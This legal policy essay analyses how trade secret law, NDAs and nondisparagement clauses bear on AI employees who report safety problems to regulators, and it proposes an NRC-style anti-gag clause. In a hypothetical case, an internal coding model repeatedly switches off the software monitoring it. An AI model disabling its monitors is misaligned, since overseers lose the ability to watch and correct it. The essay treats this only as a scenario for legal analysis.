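The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption about what secrecy is for. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) give two main justifications for trade secret law, which are that it encourages innovation by stopping competitors from copying for free and that it polices the wrongful taking of information. They set the second aside because they are writing about disclosures the law requires companies to make, which involve no taking. An employee who copies a file without permission does take information, so the argument can defeat a company's claim against the report but leave it a claim about the copying.

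### What AI developers may legitimately keep secret

According to the intellectual property blog Written Description (2025), the usual considerations favour trade secrecy for parts of an AI system such as its algorithms, code, training data, architecture, weights and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). The main reason is that companies can easily keep them secret. They are also valuable, since a competitor with the weights could run the model without paying to train it.

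Security is another reason for secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies may limit what they reveal about training data to make their models more secure and to protect intellectual property and competitive advantages. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* adds that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign powers reproduce it. It also warns that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the right employee.

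California's SB 53 recognises most of these interests. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers know that something is missing, and an investigator can ask for it later.

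Embarrassment alone does not make a bad test result a legitimate secret. Cofone and Strandburg quote the scholars Graves and Katyal, who observed that companies have learned to stall calls for disclosure by labelling embarrassing information a trade secret. Trade secret law can still protect knowledge of what does not work, because a rival that knows which safeguard failed can avoid trying it. But the bare fact that a model failed a test, or that nobody ran the test, seldom helps a rival build anything.

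### Whether a regulator needs the secrets

A company could answer that regulators can work from summaries and demand documents when they want more. Cofone and Strandburg give this some support, arguing that companies can usually reveal error rates, data sources and intended uses without giving away anything valuable. An employee can often do the same by describing a failure without describing the technology behind it.

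But a regulator has to know that a summary is incomplete before it can ask for the rest. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) cites figures from other industries in which whistleblowers exposed 40 percent of frauds and internal audits only 16.5 percent. Fraud differs from a safety failure, but both are easier to see from inside a company. Even the SEC, which can already compel companies to produce documents, pays for tips. By mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025).

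Occasionally the secret is itself the danger, as with a design that makes a model's reasoning impossible to monitor.

Under the California hazardous chemicals law reproduced in LegalFix's *CA Health & Safety Code § 25512* (2019), a business that thinks its chemical inventory contains a trade secret must "nevertheless provide" it to the local agency. The business tells the agency in writing that the information is secret, and the agency must then protect it. The NRC took much the same position in 1990, writing that employers could at most ask employees to label proprietary information. The California precedent is not exact, because a chemical company hands over its own inventory and can mark the sensitive lines itself, but it does show that a safety regulator can be entitled to see a real trade secret.

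### Leaks, hackers and uneven duties of secrecy

The risk that an agency will leak or be hacked is tolerable for most trade secrets, but it is harder to accept for model weights because a thief who copies them has the model permanently. A government server holding several companies' weights would be a target for foreign intelligence services.

No report needs to include the weights, however. An investigator who has to test a model can do it on the developer's own computers. An employee can report that the security protecting the weights does not work without explaining how to get past it. The danger of hacking justifies rules about how people send the most sensitive material, but not a ban on reporting.

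LawAI suggests a designated government office or hotline that can handle AI secrets securely. It thinks the law could protect only employees who report there if companies are worried about trade secrets. In a separate commentary, LawAI argues that secure handling benefits companies, whistleblowers and the state. That seems right, but protecting only reports to one office would leave unprotected an employee who wrote to the wrong agency in good faith. A better compromise would require the secure office only for material such as model weights and working attack methods, and protect other reports to any competent authority.

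Those authorities do not all have the same duty to protect what they learn. Public.Law's *CA Lab Code Section 6322* makes it a misdemeanor for officials of California's workplace safety regulator to break their duty to keep trade secrets confidential. SB 53 has no such penalty. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit companies' reports on their internal use of models to staff with a specific need to know, but the Attorney General only has to consider the risks before passing on an employee's report. The duty is weaker still in Congress. The Constitution bars prosecuting members for what they say in debate, so a senator could read a training method into the public record.

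The third premise therefore holds better for some recipients than for others. Lawmakers can correct this more easily than employees can. California could copy the misdemeanor from its workplace safety law into SB 53, which would protect companies' secrets without stopping anyone from reporting.

Even a trustworthy official can be the wrong person to tell. Cofone and Strandburg warn that anyone who inspects secrets on the public's behalf may have interests of their own, and they think expert agencies are best suited to overseeing private companies. But when an agency is also the developer's customer, its officials may not want to hear that the product is unsafe. This is another reason employees need a choice of authorities rather than a single office.

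### Excess documents and mistaken reports

Executives fear giving staff "carte blanche" to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* The fear has some basis. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to the SEC, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal* (Bloch-Wehba, 2023, *Can Whistleblowing Save Tech?*). The argument that secrecy claims can stand beside reports to regulators covers the copies she gave the SEC but not those she gave the newspaper. Even a regulator will probably receive some pages unrelated to any violation in a collection that large.

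If an employee copies more files than a report to a regulator needs, the company has reason to limit the copying, and it can do so without attacking the report. It can demand the return of irrelevant files, or sue an employee who leaves them on an unprotected laptop or takes them to a competitor. An AI company has a stronger interest than most in limiting copying, because a single careless copy may contain months of research.

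Some reports will also be wrong. An employee may misread a test or not know that another team has fixed the problem, and the company must then spend time answering questions. If the inquiry becomes public, the company's shares may fall. Keeping the inquiry confidential reduces this harm. Whistleblower laws generally require only a reasonable belief, because employees who had to be certain would seldom report anything.

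Mistakes do more damage when the agency cannot recognise them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) concludes that a whistleblower programme must both attract tips and process them. Cofone and Strandburg point out that judging a machine-learning system may take expertise in both data science and the field where the system is used. An office lacking either could pursue a false alarm for months or ignore a correct warning. This risk is a good reason to hire specialists, but it does not give a company a claim against the person who sent the report.

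### Classified and export-controlled information

Classified information is an exception. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the government could classify sensitive AI research, with nuclear law as a precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning the law restricts it from the moment someone produces it, before any official reviews it. If similar rules covered a training method, an employee could not lawfully send it to a state agency or to SEC staff without the necessary clearance. The trade secret immunity would not protect the employee, because it removes liability only under trade secret law.

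But the restriction would come from the government, and the company's NDA would add nothing to it. The employee would still need a lawful way to report the problem, such as through an inspector general with the right clearance. The employee could also send an unclassified description of the problem elsewhere, if it revealed nothing restricted.

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A developer could therefore argue that secrecy terms in a defence contract override its employees' right to report to California's Attorney General. The argument should fail if the contract requires only ordinary confidentiality, since a company can keep a customer's information confidential and still allow protected reports. It would be stronger if the contract expressly prohibited disclosure to state officials.

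Export controls cause less difficulty, because sending technical data to an American official inside the United States is not normally an export. The controls can restrict sending the data abroad or showing it to foreign nationals, so an employee should get legal advice before writing to the European AI Office.

A company has no legitimate interest in blocking or punishing a confidential report about a suspected violation or serious danger, as long as the recipient may lawfully receive the information and must protect it. The company still has an interest in limiting how much the employee copies and in controlling how the most dangerous material is sent.

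### Why nondisparagement is different

A company that relies on a nondisparagement clause cannot use any of these arguments about secrets, because the clause protects its reputation. It can object only that an official may come to think badly of it, not that the SEC might give the criticism to a competitor, since the criticism has no value to a competitor.

If the criticism is accurate, the official should know about it. If it is a deliberate lie, the company does not need the clause, since knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime. If it is an honest mistake, the company can correct it by answering the agency's questions.

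A nondisparagement clause with no exception for government would forbid a former researcher to tell a regulator even about an error in a published safety report. Companies have no defence for applying these clauses to government reports that is comparable to their defence for protecting trade secrets.

### One evaluation log and four recipients

Suppose a safety engineer at a large AI developer in California tests a model that the company uses internally to write code. Her log shows that the model repeatedly switched off the software monitoring it. SB 53 requires the company to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The next summary describes the monitoring as effective and leaves out the failure. The log also describes an unreleased training method.

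Her employment agreement has an NDA with no savings clause. It also has a nondisparagement clause that lets the company cancel her vested shares if she criticises it.

The omission is probably unlawful, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company could not excuse it as a redaction, since developers may redact only the documents they publish. The company might say it believed in good faith that the test was faulty, but the engineer does not have to disprove this before she reports. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law.

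| Recipient | Trade secret claim | Breach of NDA | Nondisparagement and loss of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | Should fail. The federal immunity covers confidential reports of suspected violations to state officials. | Should fail if she writes to the Attorney General, whom SB 53 names. Less certain if she writes only to the Office of Emergency Services. | Should fail at the Attorney General, because cancelling her shares would be retaliation. Less certain at the Office of Emergency Services. |
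| SEC | Should fail. The immunity also covers federal officials. | Should fail. SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority", and Rule 21F-17 also applies if the company may have misled investors. | Should fail for the same reasons. The SEC could also penalise the company for the clause. |
| Outside research group | Strong for the training method, weak for the bare test result. | Probably succeeds, unless her job allowed her to share the log. | Uncertain. California protects some statements about unlawful conduct, but opinions are more exposed. |
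| Newspaper | Strong for the training method, and publication would destroy the secret. | Probably succeeds. | Uncertain, as with the research group. |

The first row depends on which state office she chooses. Her complaint does not fit the confidential portal at the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), although that office received the summary and seems the natural place to correct it. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the portal as accepting reports of critical safety incidents and developers' risk summaries, and her complaint is neither. SB 53's definition of an incident excludes deceptive behaviour by a model in a test designed to provoke it.

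If she writes only to that office, she must rely mainly on California's general whistleblower law. The company could invoke that law's trade secret exception because of the training method. Justia's *2021 California Code, Labor Code Section 1102.5* (2021) also includes an exception for lawyer-client privilege, which the company could invoke if its lawyers had commissioned the tests, although privilege would not cover the fact that the model had failed. The Attorney General is the safer recipient, and the engineer can send the pages that show the failure and leave out the training method.

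An employee who defeats a trade secret claim could still face a claim under her NDA, because California's trade secret statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Civil Code § 3426.7* (2026), does not affect contractual remedies. But SB 53 forbids the company to enforce a contract that prevents her from reporting to the Attorney General or the SEC. If she had already left the company, SB 53 might not protect her, and she would depend more on Rule 21F-17 or on a court's view of public policy.

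The trade secret immunity and SB 53 would protect her if she reported to the SEC, even if the log contained no evidence of a securities violation. If the company had told investors that its monitoring worked, she could also rely on the SEC's rule.

An outside research group may understand the log better than either agency, but none of the three rules protects her if she sends it there. If she described only the failure, the company's trade secret claim would be weak, but the NDA would probably still cover the description. Her lawyer is a safer source of advice, because the immunity covers disclosures to attorneys.

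The nondisparagement clause is weaker than it looks if she speaks to a newspaper. California's protection for statements about "unlawful acts in the workplace" covers employment agreements as well as separation agreements, and misleading a state agency may well be such an act. She could raise the same rule against the NDA, since it also covers other documents that would prevent such statements. But legislators wrote the rule mainly to address harassment and discrimination, so relying on it would be a considerable risk.

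Going to the newspaper could also weaken her claim that she sent the log to the state "solely" to report a violation, as the trade secret immunity requires. She could argue that a court should judge each disclosure separately, but the company would cite the newspaper disclosure as evidence that she had another purpose from the start.

### An AI version of the NRC clause

The NRC's rule on employment agreements translates quite easily. In plain words, an AI version could read:

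> No agreement that affects a person's pay, shares, work for an AI developer or access to its systems may contain a term that prohibits, restricts or otherwise discourages that person from giving a government authority information about a possible violation of law, or about a substantial and specific danger to the public from the developer's AI systems.

The NRC can define protected subjects as those within its own responsibilities. No American agency has general responsibility for AI safety, so the AI version has to list the subjects. The wording about access is also new, and would cover outside evaluators, whom the federal AI whistleblower bill leaves out.

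The word "agreement" matters too, because a ban on restrictive rules, regulations and policies alone might let a company put the same restriction into individual NDAs. LawAI criticised an early version of SB 53 for this gap, and the legislature added contracts before it passed the bill.

This clause would close several gaps in the SEC's rule. The engineer could report a dangerous model even if the company had told investors nothing about it, and she could report it to an authority other than the SEC. A term that took away her shares or a whistleblower award would plainly "discourage" a report, so covering it would not require a broad reading of "impede". An agency could act on the wording alone, without arguing about whether an unenforced contract is an "action".

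It would also limit contracts more than the trade secret immunity does. The company could not use an NDA to forbid a report about a merely confidential memo, or about a danger that no law yet covers. Writing such an NDA would itself be a violation, which it is not under the Defend Trade Secrets Act.

The clause would still leave the engineer unprotected in some cases because, like the NRC's rule, it forbids a term without cancelling it. Adding a sentence that denies prohibited terms any legal effect would fix this.

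If the engineer reported a dangerous architecture that was a real trade secret but broke no law, the clause would protect her from claims under her NDA, but she would have no immunity from a trade secret lawsuit. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* proposes that whistleblowers be free to share potential trade secrets with relevant oversight bodies. Fully carrying out this proposal would require Congress to extend the immunity to reports of serious dangers, because a state cannot remove liability under federal law.

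The network also wants to protect reports that a company has broken its public commitments. SB 53 already treats a large developer's breach of its own published safety framework as a violation, so the AI clause would cover reports of such a breach. It would not cover every promise in a blog post or a speech. Adding them all could draw the government into disputes over vague slogans, so it would be sensible to add only specific public commitments about safety.

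A rule about agreements also does not stop a company from dismissing someone. Many AI researchers could lose both their income and their right to stay in the country, since, as Gitau and colleagues point out, dismissal may have that effect for employees on work visas. They want the law to treat withdrawing a visa petition in response to a report as retaliation. The clause would need a separate anti-retaliation rule alongside it to cover dismissals and visa withdrawals.

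The clause would not protect disclosures to the press or independent researchers, or settle how many documents an employee may copy. It would also not cover most contracts between companies, just as the NRC's rule did not cover the settlement between the owners of Comanche Peak. A contract in which a cloud provider promised a developer never to discuss the developer's safety incidents with the government would be covered only if it affected an individual's work or access.

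Enforcement would be the largest difference from nuclear power. The NRC can suspend a reactor's licence, so a utility has good reason to check its contracts. An AI developer has no comparable licence to lose, and SB 53's fines do not apply to gag clauses. Some authority would need the power to inspect agreements and impose fines large enough to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.
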